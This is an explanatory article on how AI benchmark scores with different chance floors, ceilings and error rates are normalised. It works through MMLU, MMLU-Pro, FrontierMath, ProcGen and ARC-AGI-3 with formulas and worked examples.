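# Normalising AI benchmark scores that have different floors and ceilings

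## Why can two scores of 70% mean different things?

Normalising benchmark scores means converting the results of different AI tests to a common scale, so that people can average them, rank models by them or plot them on one chart. Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark's raw score is the result before rescaling. It is very often an accuracy, the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. An accuracy of 70% on one test can take far less knowledge than 70% on another, even though both tests are scored from 0 to 100%.

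For several years the standard example was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled 15,908 exam-style questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and set aside 14,079 of them as the test. Each question is multiple choice, with four possible answers, one of which is right. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, which ran a popular public ranking of language models, quotes a question about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The right option names a transporter protein, and the wrong ones include an enzyme and a different class of transporter. In the original set-up, the model gives a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer.

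Multiple choice is popular because free-form answers are hard to grade automatically. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two wordings agree are the same language models being tested. A fixed list of options avoids this problem but lets a model score points by luck.

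When MMLU appeared, three smaller versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what blind guessing would yield, and the largest scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues reported 34.5% for non-specialist crowd workers and estimated about 89.8% for experts. They based the expert estimate on the 95th percentile of human exam results and made educated guesses where no such results existed.

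MMLU is a good example because its numbers are simple and well documented, though it is now obsolete as a test of leading models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best systems meet or exceed the human level on it. Hugging Face had already replaced it with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options per question. The benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis then removed MMLU-Pro from version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, as VentureBeat reported, and none of the nine evaluations in version 5.0.1 is a form of MMLU.

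A benchmark's scoring rule is as much a part of it as its questions. When Hugging Face ran the MMLU questions through three different programs, Meta's LLaMA-65B got 63.7% from one and 48.8% from another. The first program checked which letter the model produced, while the second compared the probabilities of whole answer texts. The order of models also changed, with Falcon-40B trailing LLaMA-65B under the first program and leading it under the second. No rescaling formula can correct such a difference, because the two figures are in effect results from two different tests.

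### Floor, ceiling, direction and spread

Suppose that everyone runs each test in the same way. Scores from two benchmarks can still differ in four respects.

The most familiar difference is the floor, the raw score that someone chooses to become 0 on the common scale. A natural choice is the chance level, the average raw score from random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU, 50% on a yes-or-no test and close to 0% where the model has to write its own answer. In *PoETa v2*, a suite of 44 Portuguese-language tasks, Almeida, Pires and colleagues (2025) give the example of a random model that averages 12.5% across one four-option test and one open-ended test.

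The ceiling is the raw score that becomes 1, or 100, after normalisation. Faulty questions can put a perfect score out of reach, so the ceiling may be lower than the 100% people usually assume. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives unanswerable questions as one reason for abandoning MMLU. If the answer key is wrong for 5 questions in 100, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%.

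Benchmarks also differ in whether a high number is good. The Intelligence Index includes a hallucination rate, which measures how readily a model makes up answers. A rate of 70% is a bad result. Artificial Analysis subtracts the rate from 1 before including it in the index, so 70% becomes 30%.

Spread, the distance between the models' scores on a test, gets less attention. A reader learns very little from a four-point lead without knowing which test it refers to. In early 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro scored between 87.0% and 91.2%. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can operate software tools, the top 15 scored between 56.2% and 77.5%. First place led second there by 4.2 points, about the same as the gap between first and fifteenth on MMLU-Pro.

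### The linear rule

The commonest remedy deals with the floor and the ceiling together:

normalised score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This is linear normalisation. It gives the fraction of the distance from floor to ceiling that a model has covered, and most people multiply it by 100. Almeida and colleagues use the random score as the floor and the maximum score as the ceiling. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, a study of training data in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, write the formula as (raw − b) / (1 − b), where b is the guessing score and the ceiling is fixed at a perfect 1.

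The table applies the normalisation formula to a raw score of 70%, with the chance level as the floor and 100% as the ceiling. The last column gives the raw score a model would need for a normalised score of 70.

| Test format | Floor | Calculation for a raw 70% | Normalised score | Raw score needed for a normalised 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50% | 20 / 50 | 40 | 85% |
| Four options | 25% | 45 / 75 | 60 | 77.5% |
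| Ten options | 10% | 60 / 90 | 66.7 | 73% |
| Open-ended | 0% | 70 / 100 | 70 | 70% |

So the same 70% can mean anything from 40 to 70 on the common scale. The correction is large for questions with two options and small for those with ten. Whether it is the right correction depends on whether a model that knows nothing would score about the same as blind guessing.

Within a single benchmark, the rule keeps the scores in the same order and widens every gap by the same factor, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides every result by the same positive number. In the MMLU figures from 2020, for example, crowd workers, GPT-3 and experts had raw scores of 34.5, 43.9 and 89.8. With a floor of 25, these become 12.7, 25.2 and 86.4. The gap between GPT-3 and the experts is 4.9 times the gap between the crowd workers and GPT-3, both before and after the conversion.

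Normalising changes the ratios between scores. GPT-3's raw score was about 49% of the expert score, but its normalised score is 29% of the expert's. A claim that one model is "half as good" as another therefore depends on the choice of floor.

The rule about order has a small exception. The code in Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* sets any score below the floor to 0, a step known as clipping. Two models that both score below chance therefore tie, even if their raw scores differed.

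The rule matters when comparing scores from different benchmarks. Hugging Face gives a made-up example using the three parts of MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. The murder mysteries have two options per question, the object-placement problems five and the team-allocation problems three. Raw scores of 70%, 40% and 60% become 40, 25 and 40 after normalisation. The model's raw score is ten points higher on murder mysteries than on team allocation, but its normalised scores, which account for guessing, are the same.

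Putting scores on a common scale using each test's guessing floor barely changes how far apart the models are. Stanford HAI notes that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, two OpenAI models, stood about 1 point apart on MMLU and 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro. On the common scale, the gaps become 1.3 and 10 points. Evening out the spread requires taking the floor and ceiling from the worst and best models in the comparison (observed bounds) instead of setting them in advance (fixed bounds). One drawback is that a model's score then depends on which other models are in the table.

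### How precise is a 70%?

Two scores of 70% can also differ in how far one should trust them. A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and a different selection of equally good questions would have given a slightly different result. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For an accuracy p, written as a fraction, on n questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

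standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 70% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 164), or about 3.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from 63% to 77%. On MMLU, which has 14,079 test questions, the same score has a standard error of 0.4 points and an interval from 69.2% to 70.8%.

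Normalising with fixed bounds does not improve this precision, because it multiplies the standard error by the same factor as the gaps between scores. On a two-option test, a standard error of 3.6 raw points becomes 7.2 normalised points. A lead that was too small to trust also doubles, but it is still too small to trust.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may well get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

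Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-analysed the MMLU scores of nine models and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. By the simple formula, each of these gaps (1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points) exceeds two standard errors and would be significant if it were the only comparison. They fail because Chandrahas corrects for all 36 possible pairings of the nine models, which is reasonable for a ranking but strict. Chandrahas also had only the overall accuracies, and treats three as an upper bound because a question-by-question comparison is usually more sensitive.

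Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and judged nearly half of them saturated, meaning that the test no longer reliably separates the best models. Their measure divides the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the standard error of that gap. They calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100 and its standard error is ten times larger. Using the real number of questions leaves the benchmarks in much the same order, but only 18% of them stay in the same one of the study's five saturation bands, so the ordering deserves more trust than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

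### A clash of names

Tables of benchmark scores often include a column headed "acc_norm". It comes from a widely used program for running benchmarks, the evaluation harness of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and it does not adjust scores for floors or ceilings.

The "norm" in acc_norm refers to normalising for the length of the answer options. In one common way of running a multiple-choice test, the program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to successive pieces of each option's text, then picks the option with the highest total. These logarithms are negative, so longer options tend to get lower totals. For acc_norm, the harness divides each total by the option's length in bytes before picking the winner, as Biderman and colleagues describe. Suppose a 5-byte option has a total of −5 and a 20-byte option has a total of −10. The plain method picks the short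 option, but dividing by length gives −1 and −0.5, so acc_norm picks the long one.

The result is still an ordinary accuracy, and a guesser still gets 25% on four-option questions. A score can therefore be "normalised" in one sense and raw in the other. Code posted in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, uses both senses within two lines. It reads the acc_norm value from the harness, then rescales it with a floor of 1 divided by the number of choices.

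## What score should count as zero?

For a multiple-choice test, the usual floor is 1 divided by the number of options. It comes from a simple picture of a test-taker who knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random among the n options on all the others. Every known answer earns a mark, and so does one guess in n, so

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / n

Solving for k gives

k = (accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

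Linear normalisation with a floor of 1/n and a ceiling of 1 corrects for guessing on questions with n options. If a model answers some questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest, the normalised score estimates the share it answers without guessing. On a four-option test, a raw score of 70% becomes 60%, because a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing will get about 10 of the other 40 right by chance.

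A marker can get the same result by giving one point for a right answer and subtracting 1/(n − 1) of a point for a wrong one, which is a third of a point with four options and a whole point with two. The correction is also used outside language model evaluation. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) used it to compare choice problems of different sizes and credited it to Diamond and Evans.

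### Half-knowledge and false beliefs

The derivation assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. But a model that can always rule out two of the four options, and guesses between the other two, gets 50% raw and 33 normalised without knowing any answer outright. A model that knows a third of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest also gets 50%, since a third plus a quarter of two thirds is a half. You cannot tell these two models apart from accuracy alone.

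A normalised score of 33 may be fair to both of them, since ruling out wrong answers also takes knowledge. But it is safer to read it as "a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score" than as "knows a third of the answers".

False beliefs have the opposite effect and make the estimate too low. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and chooses a tempting wrong option on the other 40. Its raw score of 60% includes no lucky guesses, but the formula still deducts for luck and gives 46.7%.

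Some tests include such traps on purpose. TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, for instance because of a popular misconception. Its multiple-choice version has between 2 and 13 options per question, and a random guesser would get 22.6%. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, was the first model to do significantly better than that. GPT-3 had not, although it scored well above chance on MMLU. TruthfulQA's questions were chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, which partly explains its result. Even so, an ignorant or misinformed model may not score the same as a random guesser.

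### How leaderboards came to use the rule

*Scaling Language Models* also applies an early, incomplete version of the correction to 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collaborative collection of more than 160 tests. These tasks had between 2 and 34 answer options. The Gopher team subtracted the chance level from the result on each question but did not divide by the remaining range. Random guessing therefore averaged zero on every task, while a perfect model would score 50 on a two-option task and 75 on a four-option one. The correction slightly raised the correlation between scores and model size, from 0.33 to 0.38 across tasks and from 0.58 to 0.62 across task categories, but the broad pattern of results stayed the same.

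Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give BIG-bench's linear normalisation formula as (raw − low) / (high − low), where "low" is the floor and "high" is the ceiling. They note that random guessing is one possible low score, and that one may want a floor above the worst possible result. For their own analysis, they redrew the test questions at random many times and used the lowest and highest resulting scores as the bounds.

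Hugging Face popularised the guessing floor with version 2 of its Open LLM Leaderboard. Each question in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, has four options, so the floor is 25%. In Hugging Face's worked example, a raw score of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.4667, or 46.67 out of 100. The floor is 0 for MATH, a set of competition problems, and IFEval, an instruction-following test, because models write their own answers.

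Benchmarks with several parts get a separate floor for each part. In the MuSR example, the leaderboard averages the three normalised scores (40, 25 and 40) to get 35.00. Averaging the raw scores and the floors first would give 56.7% and 34.4%, which normalise to 33.9. The gap is small here, but it grows when a model does much better on some formats than on others.

Normalisation changed which benchmarks on the leaderboard looked hardest, from MATH and MMLU-Pro by raw averages to MATH and GPQA. Hugging Face found that most models' GPQA scores were close to what guessing would give. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, for example, got a raw score of 28.7% on GPQA, which normalises to 4.92. Readers could mistake the raw score for modest knowledge of science, but the normalised score is plainly close to zero. Hugging Face also gives an invented example in which normalisation reverses the order of two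 models.

The same rule is still used for small models during training. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) applies it to each of the 22 tasks in an index called CORE, with random-guess accuracy as the floor, and averages the results with equal weight. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, scores 0.2565 on this index, according to a developer quoted in Willison (2026). In January 2026, the same developer could beat that score with about $73 of computing, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2.

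### The MMLU-Pro dispute

Hugging Face gave MMLU-Pro a floor of 10%, assuming that every question has ten options. In a post on its forum titled *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the user ekurtic pointed out that only 83% of the questions do, and the other 17% have between three and nine.

The true chance level is the average of 1/n over all the questions. If every question in the smaller group had nine options, the chance level would be 0.83 × 10% + 0.17 × 11.1%, or 10.2%. If they all had three, it would be 14.0%. The real figure must lie between these two, so a pure guesser would get between 0.2 and 4.4 on the leaderboard's scale instead of 0.

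The mistake matters much less for a good model. A raw 70% becomes 66.7 with a floor of 10% and 65.1 with a floor of 14%. At a raw 90%, about what the best models now score, the difference is about half a point. The order of models on MMLU-Pro itself stays the same.

There are three obvious corrections. A pooled correction keeps one floor for the whole test but sets it at the true chance level. A per-question correction gives 1 for a right answer and −1/(n − 1) for a wrong one, where n is the number of options for that question. A per-group correction groups the questions by number of options, normalises each group's accuracy and then combines the results. ekurtic first suggested the per-question version, and then a per-group version that takes an unweighted average of the groups.

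Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 830 with ten options and 170 with four. A model gets 70% of the ten-option questions and 55% of the four-option ones right, which is 67.45% overall. Random guessing would score 12.55% overall. The model's normalised score is 66.7 on the ten-option questions and 40 on the four-option ones.

| Correction | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard's 10% floor | (67.45 − 10) / 90 | 63.8 |
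| Pooled | (67.45 − 12.55) / 87.45 | 62.8 |
| Per question | 0.83 × 66.7 + 0.17 × 40 | 62.1 |
| Per group, groups equal | (66.7 + 40) / 2 | 53.3 |

The pooled and per-question results would be the same if the model knew the same share of answers in both groups. Here they differ because pooling gives slightly more weight to questions with many options. If we assume the model either knows an answer or guesses, the per-question result is the better estimate of the share of the whole test it knows.

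Averaging the groups equally produces the outlier, because it gives the 170 four-option questions the same total weight as the 830 others, so each of them counts almost five times as much. The distortion would be worse on the real MMLU-Pro. If every number of options from three to ten occurs, there are eight groups, and the ten-option group would supply 83% of the questions but only an eighth of the score. Small groups would also add a lot of noise to the average.

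Weighting each group by its number of questions removes the problem and gives exactly the per-question result. Another user brought up the weights, and ekurtic agreed that all questions should count the same. A Hugging Face maintainer defended the 10% floor as a practical way to stay consistent, but welcomed the grouping idea and planned to add it to the next release. The maintainers later closed the thread for inactivity.

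### Error bars and clipping

Normalising stretches the standard error by the same factor as the gaps between scores:

normalised standard error = raw standard error / (ceiling − floor)

Normalising scores on a four-option test with a ceiling of 100% increases the standard error by a third. If GPQA has 198 questions, as in the widely used Diamond subset, a raw score of 60% has a standard error of 3.5 points. The normalised score of 46.7 has a standard error of 4.6 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 38 to 56. Printing normalised scores with the raw error bars makes the results look more certain than they are.

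Clipping negative normalised scores to 0 biases the average upward. A pure guesser on 198 four-option questions has an expected score of 25%, with a standard error of 3.1 points, or 4.1 after normalising. Without clipping, lucky and unlucky guessers balance out and the average normalised score is 0. With clipping, the unlucky half get 0 and the lucky half still average about 3.3, so the overall average is about 1.6. In general, a pure guesser's average clipped score is roughly 0.4 times the normalised standard error (the exact factor is 1/√(2π) for normally distributed scores).

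The table shows how a guesser scores on 198 questions in three formats. The last column gives the unclipped normalised score of a model that gets every question wrong.

| Options | Raw standard error | Normalised standard error | Average after clipping | Score for 0% raw, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3.6 | 7.1 | 2.8 | −100 |
| Four | 3.1 | 4.1 | 1.6 | −33.3 |
| Ten | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 | −11.1 |

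Splitting a test into parts and clipping each part makes the bias larger, since each part has fewer questions. Three sets of 66 four-option questions, clipped separately, would give a guesser an average of 2.8, instead of 1.6 for one set of 198. The Open LLM Leaderboard clips this way on MuSR and on BBH, a collection of 23 hard BIG-bench tasks. Clipping has almost no effect on stronger models. For a model whose true normalised score is 10, the bias on 198 four-option questions is about 0.02 points. Clipping therefore raises the weakest models' scores and slightly narrows the gap between them and the rest.

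Clipping can still be justified because the penalty for scoring below chance depends heavily on the format (see the last column of the table), and one very bad result on a yes-or-no task can pull down a whole average. *Base model evaluation* (sampathchanda, 2025) reports CORE results for a small GPT-2-style model. Its average is 0.1976, which includes a score of −0.5218 on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test. Setting that score to 0 would raise the average to 0.221 and close about 40% of the gap to GPT-2's 0.2565.

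Not all developers compute CORE the same way. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) clips each task's score at 0 because some scores fall slightly below the random baseline. A clipped CORE average is a different measure from an unclipped one, even if both are called CORE.

Other benchmarks limit negative scores without setting each one to zero. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents tune the settings of machine-learning experiments, limits each score to the range from −1 to 1. An agent that makes things worse still loses points, but no single task can dominate the average. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, averages the scores of all responses, then replaces the average with 0 if it is negative. Bad responses can then offset good ones, which removes the bias for any model clearly above zero overall. For multiple-choice tests, clipping the final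 average (or not clipping at all) seems better than clipping every part.

### Other candidates for zero

Random guessing is a weak baseline when one answer is more common than the others. On a yes-or-no test where "yes" is right 62% of the time, someone who flips a coin gets 50% on average, but someone who always answers "yes" gets 62% without reading a question. A model with a raw score of 65% gets a normalised score of 30 if the floor is 50%, and 8 if the floor is 62%. If the aim is to show that a model has used the questions at all, the score from always giving the most common answer is the fairer floor.

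The two floors are easy to confuse. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* describes the zero of CORE as random-guess accuracy, while *SMELT* (2026), a study of a language-model design, calls it a "reference baseline" belonging to version 2 of the benchmark. To convert a CORE result back into an accuracy, a reader needs the number used as zero for each task.

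Researchers often test many wordings of a prompt, or many sets of worked examples, and report the best score. A higher floor is appropriate in this case too. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that the best of t prompts should be compared with the best of t random guessers. If F(j) is the probability that one guesser gets at most j questions right, the probability that all t do so is F(j) to the power t. One can use this to calculate the average score of the best guesser.

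On a test of 100 two-option questions, the best of ten random guessers scores 57.5% on average. A raw score of 60% normalises to 20 if zero is set at the usual 50%, but only to 6 if zero is set at 57.5%. The effect is smaller on longer tests. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to average 57.5%.

Yauney and Mimno tested the idea on six small language models and 16 tasks from BIG-bench, with at most 200 questions per task and generally 200 different prompts. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the best random guesser. These 56 cases were concentrated in a few tasks, and the researchers had deliberately compressed the models to make the setting difficult, so 22% is not a general rate of false successes. In a further test, the stronger floor was a better predictor than the ordinary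 one of whether the chosen prompt would beat chance on fresh questions.

This floor suits a researcher who has searched for a good prompt. A leaderboard that runs each model once with a fixed prompt has t = 1, so the calculation gives the ordinary chance level.

*PRBench* needs another kind of zero. Its graders check each response against a list of criteria, some of which carry negative points, so there is no natural guessing score to use as zero. Besides the clipped average, *PRBench* proposes adjusting each score by the lowest score possible under that prompt's criteria. Without this adjustment, a test designer could lower everybody's results just by adding penalties or rewording a positive criterion as a negative one.

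### Measuring the floor in ProcGen

In games, researchers can't calculate the chance level from the number of options, so they have to measure it. ProcGen is a suite of 16 simple video games with automatically generated levels, used to test whether an AI agent can cope with levels it has not met before. The conventional zero for each game is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. Such an agent can still learn which buttons raise its score on average.

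*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) measured how a player pressing the 15 available buttons at random would score in eight of the ProcGen games. The random player played each game 384 times on training levels and 384 times on new levels. It scored within 0.06 of the conventional zero in seven games, but in CoinRun it scored −0.34 on new levels and −0.41 on training levels.

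CoinRun's conventional floor and ceiling are 5 and 10 game points, but the random player averaged only 3.28 on new levels. Keshari's trained agents averaged 5.72, which gives a normalised score of (5.72 − 5) / 5, or 0.14, on the conventional scale. Using the random player's average as the floor gives (5.72 − 3.28) / (10 − 3.28), or 0.36, which is more than twice as high.

Both figures are valid. The random player is the right floor for testing whether an agent has learned anything, and the blind agent is the right floor for testing whether it uses what it sees. Dodgeball shows why one might want both. The agents trained on it averaged 1.09 points on new levels, significantly above the random player's 0.47, but their conventional score was −0.02 because they did not beat the blind agent. Keshari therefore calls random play a weak reference and suggests the blind agent or the best single action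 as stricter ones.

A measured floor has its own error bar. In Heist, another of the games, the random player averaged 3.15 points with a standard error of 0.24, and the agents averaged 2.88 with a standard error of 0.21. The uncertainty of the difference has to include both errors, and Keshari could not distinguish the agents from chance. The agents had only a short training run, so these results are weak evidence of how well a fully trained agent would do, but the floor would be uncertain however long the agents trained.

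### What a score below chance can mean

The first explanation to rule out for a negative score is bad luck. On 198 four-option questions, about 95% of random guessers will score within 8 normalised points of zero, so a score of −5 needs no special explanation, but a score of −30 does.

Normalised scores near or below zero often occur because the scoring program could not read the answers. Suppose a model would get 55% on a four-option test, a normalised score of 40, but puts half its answers in a form that the program does not recognise. Its raw score falls to 27.5% and its normalised score to 3.3. A guesser with the same fault would get −16.7. The first version of Hugging Face's leaderboard included a maths test, GSM8K, on which the program treated a colon as the end of the answer. Several models, mostly from the company 01.AI, scored 0 on it but later did decently on harder maths problems.

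One remedy is to leave unreadable answers out of the average. *EQ-Bench* (2023), a 60-question test of emotional understanding, does this, but fails a model outright if fewer than 50 of its answers are readable. Excluding unreadable answers keeps formatting from lowering the score, but it can favour a model whose unreadable answers fall on the hardest questions. Publishing the share of unreadable answers next to the score would help readers judge how much the exclusion could have affected it.

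A model that refuses every question on a four-option test scores −33.3 after normalisation. If the leaderboard clips negative scores to 0, the model looks the same as one that guessed. This matters particularly on tests of hazardous knowledge, where developers want low scores.

A model can also score below random play by being consistently wrong. Keshari's agents assign a probability to each button, and can either sample from these probabilities or always press the most likely button. In the game Miner, sampling gave the agents 5.93 points on new levels, about five times the random player's 1.17, but always pressing the most likely button gave the same agents 0.60. In Heist, always pressing the most likely button solved about 5% of new levels, against 32% for random play. A plausible reason is that an agent with only a slight preference for one button will repeat a failing move forever, while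 a random player eventually reaches the goal by chance. Another possible explanation was that the agents split probability among buttons with identical effects, but Keshari found that merging those buttons did not help.

On a yes-or-no test, consistent error is a sign of knowledge. A model that gets 20% of a long test right would get 80% if someone reversed all its answers, so it must be picking up something about the questions. The cause may be a trap in the wording or a mistake in the answer key. The model's normalised score of −60 would prompt someone to investigate, but a leaderboard that clips negative scores would show 0.

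## What score should count as full marks?

The simplest ceiling is a perfect score. It needs no extra data and works well if a perfect score is possible. If some of the answer key is wrong, a better ceiling is 100% minus the share of faulty questions. A third option is a reference score, taken from a person, a group of people or another model. A normalised score of 100 then means "as good as the reference", and a model can score above 100.

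The floor matters most for weak models and the ceiling for strong ones. On a four-option test with a floor of 25%, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 95% raises the normalised score of a model with 30% raw accuracy from 6.7 to only 7.1, but raises that of a model with 90% from 86.7 to 92.9.

### Errors in the answer key

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original maths problems written by mathematicians. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the share was 42%. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 version corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4.

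Many models had been tested only on the old version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI still uses their results in its Capabilities Index, which combines 59 benchmarks with a statistical model. Before fitting it, Epoch rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores 0 and, where it knows the error rate, the highest possible score is 1. It puts the old version's error rate at 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4. Guessing scores close to zero on these problems, so rescaling just means dividing by the share of problems without errors. A raw score of 40% becomes 40 / 0.57, or about 70%, on Tiers 1 to 3 and 40 / 0.60, or about 67%, on Tier 4.

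The Tier 4 rate does not quite match the list of changes, since 19 faulty problems out of 50 is 38%. Epoch may have left out the two public Tier 4 problems, which would give 19 out of 48, or 39.6%. The choice of rate changes the normalised value of a raw 40% score by about two points.

Dividing in this way assumes that models earn no credit on faulty problems. Let e be the share of faulty problems, s a model's accuracy on the sound ones and c the share of faulty ones for which it gets a mark. Then

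raw accuracy = (1 − e) × s + e × c

and dividing by (1 − e) gives

rescaled score = s + c × e / (1 − e)

If a model earns no marks on faulty problems (c = 0), its rescaled score equals its accuracy on the sound ones. Otherwise the rescaled score is too high. If 43% of the problems are faulty, the rescaled score rises by 7.5 points for every 10% of the faulty problems that earn a mark. A model that solves 95% of the sound problems and earns marks on 10% of the faulty ones has a raw score of 58.5% and a rescaled score of 102.5.

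A model can earn a mark on a faulty problem in several ways. It may make the same mistake as the problem's author, the problem may omit a condition that most solvers would assume anyway, or the answer may have been in the model's training data.

Epoch AI's older analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, gives some evidence of how often this happened. It pooled every available run of every model and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. The same share of Tiers 1 to 3 later proved sound. The pooled score is therefore compatible with the no-credit assumption only if the models had between them solved every sound problem. It seems more likely that they had missed a few sound problems and got marks on a few faulty ones, though the score alone can't show which happened.

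OpenAI's GPT-5, run 32 times, seemed to level off below 50%, which looked far from full marks. With the lower ceiling of 57% as full marks, its score could have been as high as 88 out of 100.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all scores rose on the corrected version while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Where a model has taken both versions, the index uses only the new result. This is sensible, because rescaling an old score also assumes that the sound problems were as hard as the faulty ones. If the errors were concentrated in the hardest problems, the rescaled scores would be too high for the older models. Comparing rescaled and new scores for models that took both versions would test that assumption.

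Epoch's rule applies only to known error rates, so an unaudited benchmark keeps a ceiling of 100%. Auditing a faulty benchmark therefore raises its normalised scores relative to those of an equally faulty benchmark that hasn't been audited.

An earlier paper, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024), found a similar problem in MMLU. It rechecked 5,700 questions by hand, published them as MMLU-Redux and estimated that 6.49% of the test's questions contained an error. In virology, 57% of the questions it checked had errors. With a floor of 25%, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 93.5% to account for the errors raises the normalised score for a raw 90% from 86.7 to 94.9. But 93.5% is probably too low a ceiling, because a good model can still get some of the faulty questions right. For example, if two options are correct and the key lists only one, the model may still pick the one in the key.

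On multiple-choice tests a guesser gets marks on faulty questions too, which might seem to break the no-credit assumption. In the simplest case it does no harm. Suppose the key marks one wrong option as right on a share e of the questions, and a model knows the true answer to a share k of all questions and guesses among n options on the rest. It loses the mark on every faulty question it knows, and its guesses succeed one time in n on sound and faulty questions alike. So

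raw accuracy = (1 − e) × k + (1 − k) / n

Linear normalisation with a floor of 1/n and a ceiling of 1 − e then gives exactly k. For example, a model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test whose answer key is wrong on 5% of questions has a raw score of 67%, which normalises to (67 − 25) / (95 − 25) = 60%. With a ceiling of 100%, the normalised score would be 56%.

### Human players in ARC-AGI-3

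ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by experiment. Its ceiling comes from people who were also seeing each game for the first time.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives the score for each completed level as

level score = min(1, h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. An unfinished level scores 0. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The designers squared the ratio because otherwise a model would get half marks for taking twice as many actions as a person. With squaring, half marks go to a model that takes about 41% more.

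Later levels count for more, partly because a player can sometimes pass the early levels by luck. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A model that finishes only the first four levels can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%, for the game. The total score is the unweighted average over games.

To save money, ARC Prize planned to stop a model once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level. Stopping there lowers the score for that level only slightly, since finishing at that point would earn only (1/5)², or 4%. It may lower the overall score more if the model would have played the later levels well.

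When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, its human baseline was the second-best of about ten testers. In April, ARC Prize replaced this with the median tester and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. On at least one level, an early choice that players had to make blind could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline near the best human result rewarded luck. And a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could not reach 100% overall, because performance above 100% on a level did not count.

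Suppose five testers finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 50 actions. The baseline moves from the second-best result, 24, to the median, 30. A model that takes 40 actions used to score (24/40)², or 36%, and now scores (30/40)², or 56%. A model that takes 24 actions goes from 100% to the new maximum of 115%. When an even number of people finish, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two, so with four finishers the baseline is the third-best result.

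The position of the cap in the formula now matters. In the original equation it sits inside the square, which made no difference at 1, but 1.15 squared would allow a level score of 132%. According to *VISTA* (2026), a study of an AI agent that plays these games, the official scorer squares first and then caps:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

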